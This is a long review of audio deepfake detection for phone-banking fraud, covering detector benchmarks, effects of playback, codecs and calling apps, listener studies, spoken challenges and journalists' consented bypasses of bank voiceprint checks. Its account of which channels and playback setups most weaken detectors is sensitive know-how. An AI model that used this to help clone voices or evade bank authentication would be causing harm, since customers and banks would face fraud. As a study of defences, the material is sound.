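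Delgado and colleagues compared their small spectrogram detector with two far larger ones built on WavLM, a pretrained speech model. They set the false alarm rate at 1% and averaged the results of decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. With all the training data, one of the WavLM detectors did best overall, catching 88.2% of the injected speech and 76.3% of the played-back speech. The small detector caught 89.4% of the injected speech, the best result of the three, but did less well on playback. Its lead over that WavLM detector on injected speech was only three or four segments out of 295, so the two were effectively level.

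The study reports that its approach improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on the role-played calls. These are relative figures. The 39% matches a fall in the front-runner's missed detection rate from 25.2% to 15.3% on a pooled sample of the public collections. If the 57% describes the same detector in the same way, over both kinds of attack, the version trained only on base data missed between 40% and 50% of the synthetic speech in the calls.

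#### Training data and model size

On the calls, adding the presented clips generally helped more than adding the augmented data, even though there was about seven times as much augmented data. The small detector trained on all the data also beat both large detectors trained only on the base data. This is probably because a detector can only learn which traces of synthesis survive a phone call from examples that have been through one. A detector trained on clean files may rely mostly on traces that the line removes, even if it is large enough to describe the sound in more detail.

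The gain from presented clips is more impressive because all the detectors, including the base version, already worked at the landline rate of 8,000 samples per second and trained on audio with simulated codec compression. The clips must therefore have added something the simulation left out, such as the effects of the loudspeaker, the room, the handset's own processing or a live network. The study doesn't separate these effects.

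The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models because the team kept WavLM itself fixed and trained only the layers on top of it. Those layers have about 1.1 million parameters in the front-runner and 0.3 million in the other WavLM detector, while the "small" detector has 3.6 million adjustable parameters. Adjusting WavLM as well might improve both detectors. The results are good evidence that size can't make up for missing data. They are much weaker evidence of how much size helps once the data is good, though the front-runner's lead on playback suggests that it does help.

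#### What the equal error rate hides

Extra training data can lower the EER without reducing misses at a strict threshold. In the front-runner's full results on ASVspoof 5, the effect depends on the kind of data added.

| Training data | EER | Missed at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.2% | 46.7% |
| Base and augmented | 5.5% | 48.4% |
| Base and presented | 4.4% | 28.4% |
| All three | 3.8% | 33.8% |

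At a 1% false alarm rate, the version with an EER of 5.5% missed nearly half of the synthetic clips, while the one with an EER of 4.4% missed little more than a quarter. The version with the lowest EER did not have the fewest misses. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the few genuine recordings that score as most synthetic. Extra training data can lower the EER by separating most genuine and synthetic clips further, yet still leave a few genuine recordings with high scores. The threshold then has to stay above nearly all of those scores, so many synthetic clips fall below it.

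Training with presented clips did not give the best results on every test set. On In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings, the detector trained with augmented data missed 3.3% of the fakes, while the one trained with presented clips missed 20.3%. Realistic phone data appears to help most when the detector will be used on phone calls.

#### How far to trust the study

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it has marketed Nuance Gatekeeper, a caller-authentication product with detectors for synthetic speech and playback. The product's documentation, *Synthetic speech detection performance considerations*, criticises public benchmarks much as the study does, for relying on digital content and audiobook reading. A company with access to call-centre audio gains if customers believe that such audio matters more than a clever model. Other teams' results are consistent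 with the finding, but the call dataset is private, so outsiders can't check the figures or run their own detectors on it.

The test is also too small for its results to be as precise as they seem. One per cent of 1,143 genuine segments is about 11, so a few unusual callers could move the threshold and noticeably change the detection rates. The genuine callers were volunteers playing customers, and their phones and surroundings may be less varied than those of a bank's real customers.

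### Injection and playback

The best-performing detector missed 23.7% of synthetic speech in calls with playback, compared with 11.8% in calls without it. The two sets of calls were not matched, so differences in the speech engines, phones or participants could account for some of the gap.

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested detectors on clips before and after re-recording, though not over a phone line. They played genuine and synthetic clips in six languages through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the originals to 18.2% on the re-recordings. It recognised genuine clips almost as well after re-recording (97.7%, down from 98.3%), but the share of fakes it caught fell by 29 to 42 percentage points, depending on the synthesizer. For the cloning system XTTS v2,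 the share fell from 100% to 59%.

Playing audio through a loudspeaker therefore mostly causes the detector to miss synthetic speech, and seldom causes it to flag real speech as fake. This is probably because the loudspeaker, room and microphone alter the whole sound and blur the faint traces that the detector relies on. Noise doesn't explain the effect, since adding it to the original clips changed the results by about three points at most. A bank would have trouble noticing these misses because they produce no extra complaints from genuine customers.

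Whether a detector mistakes fake speech for real or real speech for fake can depend on its training data. Müller and colleagues note that detectors trained on some older datasets treat all poor-quality audio as fake, so they also reject re-recordings of real speech.

In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) found that detectors trained on existing collections averaged 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio, not much better than guessing. They built a collection with 11 text-to-speech systems and more than 13,000 speakers, in which about half the genuine clips and half the synthetic clips had been played through a loudspeaker. They count replayed genuine speech as an attack too, since a fraudster might play a recording of the real customer. Their best detector, trained on this collection, had an EER of 0.27% on familiar synthesizers and playback equipment, but 11.86% when the speakers, synthesizers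 and equipment were all new.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut the 11.86% to 3.05% in *ReplayFactor* by training a detector to judge separately whether a voice is human and whether it has come through a loudspeaker, with extra hand-designed sound features for the second judgement. The detector still did poorly on Müller and colleagues' recordings. The team also recorded about 185,000 synthetic clips in Chinese, using 22 text-to-speech systems, nine loudspeakers, eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses. After training on part of that collection, the detector correctly labelled 97.0% of replayed fakes from new synthesizers, 83.0% of those from new devices and 73.8% when both were new.

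Unfamiliar equipment therefore hurt detection more than unfamiliar synthesizers did, although most benchmark research focuses on synthesizers. This is a problem for banks, because their callers use far more varied equipment than the study's nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. The team reports no false alarm rate with its three percentages, so they can't be compared with Microsoft's 76.3%. Several team members work for Ant Group, a Chinese payments company.

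Nuance sells a separate playback detector to work alongside its synthetic speech detector, and Delgado and colleagues think such a component would improve their 76.3%. It probably would, though with more false alarms. Every played-back clip in their training data was synthetic, so a detector trained on it may already lower its error by recognizing the sound of a loudspeaker, whoever is speaking. This helps against a fraudster who uses a loudspeaker but not against injection, and it could flag a customer whose equipment sounds similar.

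### Calling apps, codecs and sound processing

Injected speech avoids the loudspeaker but still crosses the network. To measure the network's effect on internet calls, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, injected genuine and synthetic speech into calls on seven platforms (Zoom, QQ, WeChat, DingTalk, Lark, VooV and Telegram) and recorded what arrived at the other end. The recordings and originals total about 600 hours and include speech from seven text-to-speech and three voice-conversion systems. Most clips exist in both original and transmitted versions, so the team could test the same detector on the same kind of speech before and after a call.

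A detector built on the pretrained model XLS-R and trained on the untransmitted audio had an EER of 5.4% on untransmitted test clips and 13.8% on transmitted ones. The average hides wide differences between the platforms:

| Platform | EER after transmission |
|---|---|
| Zoom | 6.8% |
| DingTalk | 12.6% |
| WeChat | 13.1% |
| VooV | 16.1% |
| Lark | 16.7% |
| Telegram | 19.1% |
| QQ | 20.4% |

The platforms don't disclose how they process sound, so the study can't explain why Zoom does so little harm and QQ so much. It shows that a result on one calling service doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

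The team also trained the same detector on eight public collections. These versions had error rates of 30% to 51% on the untransmitted clips, and sending the clips through a call made little difference to most of them. The version trained on ASVspoof 5, for example, went from 42.5% to 44.9%. It was already so inaccurate that the call could make it only slightly worse, and a better phone line would not fix it. Poor results on call audio are therefore not always caused by the channel. A test needs untransmitted audio for comparison to identify the cause, and the role-played calls in the Microsoft study had none.

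*RTCFake* leaves out the telephone network and loudspeaker playback. Its speech comes from existing recordings, so it contains no interruptions, hesitations or answers to questions. It also reports only EERs.

In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), mainly at Loughborough University, simulated calls instead of placing real ones, which let them change one factor at a time. They passed 4,000 clips through six codecs used in mobile and internet calls, each at five rates of packet loss from 0% to 20%. With no packets lost, compression alone raised the EER of three older detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points and that of the team's own three designs by 2.3 points. Results generally worsened a little further as more packets were lost. All the audio was wideband, so the results don't cover the narrowband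 audio of ordinary landlines.

Codecs are only part of what happens to the sound, because phones and calling apps process speech before they compress it. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*, imitated that processing with modules from WebRTC, the open-source software behind many browser calls. Starting from the clean ASVspoof 2019 test clips, they added echo and background noise as a room would, and applied each stage of clean-up in its usual order. A published detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST got steadily worse:

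| Stage reached | EER |
|---|---|
| Clean audio | 0.2% |
| Echo added | 2.2% |
| Echo cancellation | 2.3% |
| Background noise added | 6.3% |
| Noise suppression | 5.8% |
| Automatic volume control | 12.7% |
| Removal of silence | 22.2% |

Noise suppression slightly reduced the error, but the error rose sharply when the software then evened out the volume and cut the silences. Each module had a limited effect on its own, but together they raised the error by more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because each one amplifies the distortions left by the one before. All seven published detectors in the test ended with an error of at least 16.8%, and AASIST without a pretrained model reached 47.1%, close to guessing.

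The last step also removes the silences that gave detectors a shortcut on the 2019 collection, so part of the jump from 12.7% to 22.2% may reflect a flaw in the old data more than an effect of phone calls. The simulation leaves out codecs, packet loss and narrow bandwidth, and all of its fakes come from 2019 synthesizers.

Tsutsumi, Gotoh and colleagues (2026) included speaker verification in *Domain Adaptation for Deepfake Audio Detection under Degraded Channel Conditions*, presented at the Odyssey speech conference. They evaluated 11 recent cloning systems on speech recorded in phone calls, Telegram calls and face-to-face interviews. The strongest clones raised the speaker verifier's EER from 0.91% to 11.63%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 43% to 83% of clones that passed the verifier in the test by Hong and colleagues, because they kept a threshold chosen for ordinary impostors,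 while an EER assumes that the threshold has moved to balance the errors. A bank using the threshold that gives an 11.63% EER would reject almost 12% of its real customers and accept almost 12% of the clones.

The pretrained spoof detectors in the study could not solve this problem for the verifier, because their equal error rates approached 50% when the channel differed from the one in their training data.

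### How much retraining recovers

Four of the studies allow a rough comparison of how much retraining helps. If a channel raises a detector's EER from 5% to 15%, and retraining brings it down to 8%, then retraining has recovered seven of the ten lost points, or 70%. The table gives this percentage, calculated from the published figures. "Plain retraining" means adding distorted audio to the training data, and "special method" means a training procedure designed to handle distortion.

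| Study | Channel | Points of EER lost | Recovered by plain retraining | Recovered by special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated codecs | 2.3 | All | Not tested |
| Xue and colleagues | Internet calling platforms | 8.4 | 62% | 84% |
| Müller and colleagues | Loudspeaker playback | 13.5 | 53% | Not tested |
| Xue and colleagues | Echo, noise and sound processing | 22.0 | 22% | 57% |

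The special methods in the two studies led by Xue both train the detector on each clip before and after distortion, penalising it when its internal descriptions of the two versions differ too much. This pushes the detector to rely on traces that survive the distortion. *RTCFake* compares the descriptions of whole speech sounds, such as vowels, because these changed less in transmission than the descriptions of shorter slices of audio.

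Detectors recovered fully only where the test closely resembled the training data. Shi and colleagues used the same six codecs and the same families of fakes for training and testing. Tsutsumi and colleagues adapted their detector to call audio and got its EER below 2% on cloning systems included in the adaptation. They report a marked improvement on other systems. In *RTCFake*, the retraining audio had passed through Zoom and QQ. Plain retraining brought the EER to 4.9% on Zoom and 8.9% on QQ, but left it between 11% and 12.2% on Lark, VooV and Telegram. Even with the special method, unfamiliar background noise raised the error from 3.9% to between 9% and 13%, with echo and rain the worst.

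The drop in performance caused by playback seems harder to fix by retraining. Müller and colleagues retrained their detector with acoustic measurements of the same rooms, loudspeakers and microphones used in their test, which no bank would have, and still recovered only about half of the drop.

Retraining can also make a detector worse on clean audio, but that may not matter to a bank. In the study of echo and sound processing, a detector trained only on processed speech had an EER of 11.8% after the full chain, against 17.4% for one trained on a mixture, but the EER on clean files rose from 0.2% to 7.1%. Social media companies could not accept that increase because they receive both clean and processed speech, whereas a call centre could because it receives only processed speech.

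Researchers disagree on whether training data has to come from real calls, which are slow and expensive to collect. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, found that it does not. They studied a related task, identifying which synthesizer made a fake, and attributed most of the performance loss on telephone audio to codecs and less to the narrow bandwidth. Training on artificially distorted data worked better than training on real telephone data, cutting the EER by a relative 20.1%. Delgado and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, because training on their presented clips greatly improved detectors that had already trained with simulated codecs.

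The two findings may be compatible. Software can reproduce a codec exactly, so simulation should work well when compression causes most of the harm, which fits the complete recovery that Shi and colleagues saw. Loudspeakers, rooms and handsets are harder to imitate, and about two-fifths of Microsoft's presented fakes had been played through a loudspeaker. A bank could reasonably simulate the codecs and spend its money on recording playback through as many devices as possible. A direct test would train one detector on simulated calls and another on real ones, with injection and playback kept separate. Delgado and colleagues did not run that comparison.

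Even with all three kinds of training data, Microsoft's leading detector missed about one in eight injected segments and nearly one in four played-back ones at a 1% false alarm rate. The other studies don't report misses at a fixed false alarm rate, so it is unclear whether their detectors would do better. The lowest EER on *RTCFake*'s transmitted audio was 6.8%, but a detector with a low EER can still miss many fakes at a fixed false alarm rate. On ASVspoof 5, Microsoft's detector had an EER of only 3.8% and missed a third of the fakes.

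## Deciding during a live call: software, listeners and challenges

Nearly all of these tests used finished recordings, but a bank needs an answer before it sends the money. Singh and colleagues point out that most detectors assume the whole file is available, and that little research exists on detecting synthetic speech as it streams in. During the call, the clerk can also listen for a fake or ask the caller to do something that live synthesis handles badly, and researchers have tested both methods.

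### How a detector scores a stream

A streaming detector cuts the incoming sound into short windows, scores each one and combines the scores. Chinchmalatpure, Chinchmalatpure and Chavan (2026), in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, describe a simple version. Their software estimates the probability that each second of sound is synthetic. It raises an alarm when the average over the last few seconds passes a threshold, or when enough recent windows do. A single window is unreliable because it may contain little more than a breath, a pause or a burst of noise.

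How far back a detector averages its scores matters most when the speaker changes mid-call. Suppose a person talks to the bank for a minute and then lets a machine take over. The detector scores human speech at 0.1 and synthetic speech at 0.9, and it raises the alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. If it averages over the whole call, the machine can talk for a minute before the alarm sounds, compared with three seconds if it averages over only the last five.

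With the shorter memory, a few odd seconds of genuine speech can set off the alarm, and a long call gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If it made 60 independent decisions during a call, each with a 1% false alarm rate, it would flag 45% of genuine calls. The real figure would be lower, because the same voice on the same line tends to get similar scores. Still, a bank can't predict from the false alarm rate for single clips how many customers the detector will flag over whole calls.

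*Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) describes a design better suited to a handover. It scores two-second windows, moving forward one second at a time, and smooths the results. Speech counts as fake once the score reaches 0.55, and as real again only when the score falls below 0.35. With a single threshold, the verdict could switch back and forth when the score was close to it. A window that straddles the handover contains both voices, which blurs the boundary over about two seconds. The design also works on finished one-minute conversations, and the smoothing uses about a second of later sound, so a live version would lag a little. Most benchmarks label each clip as entirely real or entirely fake, so their error rates don't cover handovers.

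### How long a decision takes

Commercial detectors can analyse speech in less time than a caller takes to say it. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by that vendor, lists processing times per file. The company's own two detectors took 89 and 118 milliseconds, Pindrop's took 282, and the slowest, from Resemble, took 1,164. Most of these figures come from the vendors. The fastest detector's processing time was 3% of the length of the audio, so the files must have been about three seconds long, which is more than twice the slowest detector's processing time.

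Detectors can also run without a data centre. Pascu and colleagues made theirs about 40% faster by cutting down the pretrained model, and built it into a browser plug-in that keeps the audio on the user's device. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that analyses sound using only simple whole-number operations, such as addition and comparison, so that inexpensive hardware inside a network can screen calls as they pass through. The paper leaves the detector's performance on unfamiliar synthesizers to future work, although some of the worst failures in benchmarks have occurred on such synthesizers.

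Software can also process a call quickly and still warn late. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tested software that listens for scams in general, whether the speaker is a person or an AI voice. On both servers, the software processed sound faster than it arrived. The paper treats the delay between the start of a fraud and the warning as a separate quantity, and leaves measuring it on natural calls to later work.

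That delay depends mostly on how much speech the detector needs, and there is little evidence about how errors fall as it hears more. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) tests the hardest case, clips of 0.5 to 2 seconds with codec compression and packet loss, and reports better results than nine existing detectors. That makes a decision within the first sentence look more feasible, but the detector may still make too many errors for a bank. In 2025 experiments summarised by Singh and colleagues, Kommineni and colleagues found that larger versions of the Whisper speech model coped better with short clips than smaller ones did, though the pattern varied between models. Delgado and colleagues averaged their call results over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, so the results don't show how much the longer wait helped.

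It also takes 30 seconds to collect 15 seconds of speech from a caller who talks for half of the conversation. A bank can usually wait that long, since a clerk has to take down the details of a transfer before making it. A curve that runs well past 15 seconds of speech would therefore be more useful to a bank.

### Detecting live voice conversion

Chinchmalatpure and colleagues tried to detect retrieval-based voice conversion, a popular form of voice conversion, in one-second windows. They used DEEP-VOICE, a public collection in which well-known people's speech is converted into each other's voices, such as Barack Obama's words in Joe Biden's voice. Its creators removed the background sound before conversion and put it back afterwards, so that a detector couldn't identify fakes just by their cleaner audio.

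The test is still too easy to support a claim about phone calls, because it covers only one conversion method and includes no phone line. The paper also recommends that future work keep all the windows from one recording, or one speaker, in either the training data or the test data. If the team didn't fully do this, the detector may have trained on other seconds of the same recordings it was tested on. The paper has an unfilled placeholder where the test accuracy should be, so it shows how one might build such a detector without showing that it works.

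For *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection by recording 100 people and using FreeVC, an open-source voice converter, to turn each person's speech into the voices of the other 99, producing 1.6 million fakes. Two established spoof detectors had AUCs of 0.751 and 0.860. An AUC of 0.860 means the detector rates a genuine clip as more suspicious than a fake in about one of every seven random pairs. The team converted finished recordings, not live calls, and many of the speakers were whispering, singing or otherwise talking oddly, so results for ordinary conversation could differ.

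### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs and played single clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 listeners. The listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones as fake but also called 32.6% of the real voices fake.

Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. This is a bigger problem for families than for banks, because a relative who picks up the phone is mostly trying to tell whose voice it is, not whether it is human. Knowing the speaker may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy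 in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one in which participants knew the professor whose voice was cloned but recognised the clone only 37% of the time.

Some of this variation comes from the listeners. *VIPBench* (2026) collected judgements from 1,290 people and includes 400 pairs that test whether a clone sounds like its source. When the researchers split the judgements in half, the two halves agreed only moderately about which pairs matched, with a reliability just under 0.6, where 1 is full agreement.

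Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from people. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. Another 50 heard the same 40 human recordings alongside AI voices that didn't imitate a particular person. They did much better, calling 41% of the AI voices and 81% of the real ones human. Because listeners called the same recordings human less often when the fakes were clones, good clones seem to make people doubt real voices. At a bank, that would mean doubting genuine customers.

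Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, human and synthetic. Breathing was among the cues that listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study mentioned most often, so removing these sounds may have made the real voices harder to recognise. But breathing may not be a good cue, because the least accurate listeners in that study relied on it more than the most accurate ones did.

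Call-centre clerks also have less attention to spare than listeners in an experiment. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to judge voice clones of four newsreaders, sometimes while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without the second task and 66% with it, which was not a significant difference. But most of the volunteers found the double task no harder than the single one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a clerk would judge voices while typing, following a procedure and calming an impatient caller.

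| Experiment | Listeners | Clones recognised as fake | Real voices called fake | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% | 44 kHz |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 38% | 22 kHz, cleaned |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices added | 50 | 30% | 28% | 22 kHz, cleaned |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 | 63% | 30% | 44.1 kHz |

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) came closest to the content of a fraudulent call in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, playing the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 people. Human speakers recorded half of the clips, and generic commercial AI voices read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so the paper's description of this as worse than guessing is unfair. Listeners labelled human voices as AI about as often as they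 labelled AI voices as AI, which is better evidence that they could not tell them apart. Many took "um" and pauses as signs of a person, but the researchers had written those into the scripts for both. With only two human speakers and two AI voices, the result may depend heavily on which voices the team picked.

None of these experiments used phone-quality audio, and a landline probably removes some of the cues listeners had. Listeners asked to tell real voices from fakes also knew that some might be synthetic, a warning a clerk doesn't get on an ordinary shift. But a call lasts longer than a test clip. Barrington and colleagues found that people did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech, but couldn't fully separate the two effects. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions.

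Even the better results would be hard to use. If one call in 1,000 came from a voice clone, a clerk as accurate as Barrington and colleagues' listeners would have a 61% chance of catching it, and would wrongly suspect about 326 of the 999 genuine customers. Training may not help much. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in one large experiment recognised 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved that only slightly.

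### Asking the caller to perform a task

A challenge is a task that a person can easily do on the phone but that live voice software tends to do badly, such as whispering a sentence or saying it with a hand cupped over the mouth. The clerk chooses the words at random during the call, so a fraudster can't prepare a recording in advance. Mittal and colleagues tested 20 such tasks in the *PITCH* trial.

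The software gives each response three penalties between 0 and 1, and averages them. The penalties are for failing to perform the task, for words that a speech recogniser can't make out, and for unnatural sound. A caller who does the task, loses a tenth of the word information and scores 4 out of 5 for naturalness gets (0 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.10. If the task is to whisper and voice conversion turns the whisper into normal speech, garbles half the words and lowers naturalness to 3, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.63. In the trial with listeners, the software treated any response scoring above 0.25 as fake.

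Ten of the 20 tasks worked poorly, with AUCs of 0.70 or less. The other ten averaged 0.887, compared with 0.560 when speakers just read a sentence. That comparison probably overstates the gain, because the score was built to grade tasks and has little to measure in ordinary speech. An ordinary spoof detector reached 0.860 on the team's recordings, so a bank that already has one might gain much less from adding the tasks.

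The team then tested people on a harder selection of clips. Half were fake, and the fakes sounded natural and closely matched the voices they imitated. Each of 91 listeners judged about 92 clips. After judging each clip, they saw the software's answer and could revise their own. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the software's answer replaced the listener's whenever the software's confidence was higher.

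| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Listeners alone | 72.6% |
| Listeners who have seen the software's verdict | 79.4% |
| Listeners, overruled when the software is more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

The tasks helped the listeners. They judged 52.2% of ordinary speech clips correctly, which is close to guessing, and an average of about 75% of clips with one of the ten tasks. The software's advice also helped, though not always. Listeners corrected 45% of their mistakes when the software was right, but they also switched away from 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong.

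Mittal and colleagues present the combination of human and machine as the best arrangement, because calling back a wrongly rejected customer is harder than restoring an email from the spam folder. But the software was more accurate without people. The combination was also right on 88.4% of ordinary speech, recorded without a task, which is above its average for the ten tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the same software's near-useless score on ordinary speech in the full collection, and it leaves some doubt about how much of the combined accuracy came from the challenges.

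Genuine customers would fail some of the tasks. Other listeners who checked the original recordings judged about 92% of attempts at the ten better tasks successful. Failing a task adds at least 0.33 to the score, which is enough by itself for a "fake" verdict, so roughly one genuine attempt in twelve could end in a false alarm. The rate may be higher for people with speech impediments, whom the team lists as a gap in the study. Three of the ten tasks also require the caller to play sound from a second device, which the researchers considered unrealistic for someone on a mobile phone. The rest take about six seconds, and most of the speakers said they would be willing to do them, though they were paid volunteers rather than real customers.

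The team did not send the audio over a phone line. A whisper is quiet and resembles noise, so a handset's noise suppression might distort a real caller's whisper, and the figures could be quite different in a call centre. A bank could check this fairly cheaply by asking its own staff to perform the tasks over ordinary lines.

The larger uncertainty is how long a challenge keeps working. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks in an earlier system by Yasur and colleagues no longer worked against FreeVC, a newer converter than the earlier team had used. The ten better tasks in *PITCH* held up against two other converters, with AUCs of about 0.88, but both were older than FreeVC. The trial did not include commercial systems such as ElevenLabs, and it left out text-to-speech because the models then available conveyed emotion and rhythm too poorly. Mittal and colleagues argue that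 some effective challenge will always exist because voice software doesn't model the physics of the human vocal tract. But they also trace some of FreeVC's failures to gaps in its training data, which a newer system may not have.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a small proof-of-concept study, tested gestures against current software that swaps faces during live video calls. A detector's AUC was 0.878 while the person sat still and averaged 0.988 during the gestures, although some gestures helped little or not at all. Challenges can therefore still work against 2026 software, at least for faces. For voices, a bank would have to retest its list of tasks whenever a new synthesizer came out, much as it would have to retrain a detector.

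## Documented bypasses of voiceprint authentication

On many phone lines, banks check a caller's voice with an automated system and no clerk listening. The system asks for a few words and either accepts the caller or asks again. Since 2017, journalists have bypassed several of these systems, always with the account holder's consent, and academics have tested commercial speaker verifiers on dozens of voices. None of the journalists needed a voice agent, because the systems ask for so little speech.

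### Journalists' tests, 2017 to 2025

The earliest case involved no synthetic speech. In May 2017 the BBC reported that its reporter Dan Simmons had enrolled in HSBC's voice ID service, and that his non-identical twin, Joe, had then got into the account by imitating him. The system rejected Joe seven times before accepting him. Another BBC researcher deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system still allowed further attempts. HSBC said it would review ways to make the check more sensitive, and pointed out that twins have similar voiceprints. A spoof detector would not have stopped Joe, because his voice was human, but a limit of seven attempts would have.

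In February 2023, Joseph Cox reported in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* that he had got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a voice clone from a free online service, after the bank's system rejected the clone several times. Lloyds told him it knew about the threat from synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures. TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo, which offered similar voice authentication in the United States, didn't respond to his questions.

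A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist used a clone of their own voice to enter their account at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Nuance supplied the verification software, which the Australian Taxation Office also used, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. The Greens, an opposition party, called on the government to redirect cybersecurity spending to the problem.

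The Centrelink case bears more directly on spoof detection than the others. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Centrelink, claimed on its website that the system included liveness detection, a check that the voice comes from a live person. If that check was active on the call, the clone passed it as well as the voiceprint comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether it was active or how strict its threshold was.

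In April 2023 Joanna Stern, a Wall Street Journal columnist, used a clone of her voice to pass the voice check on her bank's credit card line. Sherrod Brown, chair of the US Senate Banking Committee (2023), cited her test and others at HSBC and Lloyds in a letter to TD Bank. He complained that banks still marketed voice authentication as safe without telling customers about the risks. The website FutureParty names Stern's bank as Chase, whose page *Security as unique as your voice* still advertises the service.

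*Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (BBC, November 2024) describes how the reporter Shari Vahl used a clone of her voice to get into her accounts at two more British banks, Santander and Halifax. An expert had made the clone from an existing radio interview. It worked when played through studio loudspeakers at her office and through a basic tablet at home. Santander replied that voice ID was only one element of its security and that it made further checks depending on what the customer asked for. Halifax called voice ID an optional measure within a layered approach.

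No journalist seems to have published a comparable test of a bank's voiceprint system in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a 2025 test by Amanda Hoover of Business Insider, summarised in AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*. She used an AI voice to talk to a human agent at her own bank, so her test covered the agent and the bank's procedures, not a voiceprint system. The newest public evidence on voiceprints at banks is therefore about two years old, and both speech synthesis and detection have changed since then.

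### Entering an account and moving money

The tests differed in what the caller needed besides the voice and in how far the caller got.

| Test | Needed besides the voice | What the tester reached |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2017 | Account details and date of birth | Balances, recent transactions and an offer to transfer money between accounts |
| Lloyds, 2023 | Date of birth | Balances, recent transactions and transfers |
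| Centrelink, 2023 | Customer reference number | The self-service account |
| Santander and Halifax, 2024 | The customer's registered phone | The phone banking service, past the identity check |
| Hoover's bank, 2025 (human agent) | Debit card number and part of a Social Security number | The account balance, but no change of PIN or email address |

None of the testers reports moving money out of an account. Joe Simmons couldn't withdraw any, and the transfers he was offered may have been only between his brother's own accounts. Vahl stopped soon after the Santander system asked for the reason for her call. The tests show that a cloned voice can give a caller access to account information, but not whether it could also authorise a payment to a stranger.

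Of these tests, only Hoover's shows a bank refusing a riskier request after answering a simple one. This is consistent with Santander's description of its checks. However, she didn't know whether the bank had noticed the artificial voice. The bank may also refuse all such requests made by phone, in which case the voice made no difference.

Access to information can still do a lot of harm. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a fraudster posing as her bank because he knew about transactions on her account. A criminal who learns a customer's balance and recent payments could use them the same way to persuade her to make a transfer herself. The bank's stricter payment checks would then correctly confirm that she had requested it.

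The second column matters as much as the third. A date of birth or a customer number identifies someone but isn't much of a secret, and Cox points out that data breaches have made dates of birth easy to find. The voice check therefore seems to have been the main barrier to strangers at Lloyds and Centrelink. At Santander and Halifax, a criminal would also have needed Vahl's unlocked phone, which she considered difficult but quite possible to get through a street theft. Because a clone alone would not have been enough, her tests are weaker evidence against the banks' overall security than against the voice check.

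### Academic tests of commercial systems

Academics have tested more voices than journalists have, and they report failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) tested speaker verification in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the messaging app WeChat and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Azure accepted at least one of ten cloned clips for 25 of 40 people. Nine of 14 volunteers got into their WeChat accounts with a cloned voice, and Alexa accepted 62% of cloned commands. The team reported its findings to all three companies.

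The Alexa figure is the weakest evidence about voiceprints. In a few further tests, Alexa sometimes gave a different person, speaking in their ordinary voice, access to data that the voice profile was supposed to protect, so a clone's success doesn't prove that it closely matched the user's voice.

In 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published a test of voice authentication that also covered spoof detectors. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, their attack on the voice check in Amazon Connect, a call-centre product, succeeded 10% of the time in one four-second attempt and more than 40% of the time within 30 seconds. Against some less sophisticated systems, it succeeded 99% of the time after six attempts.

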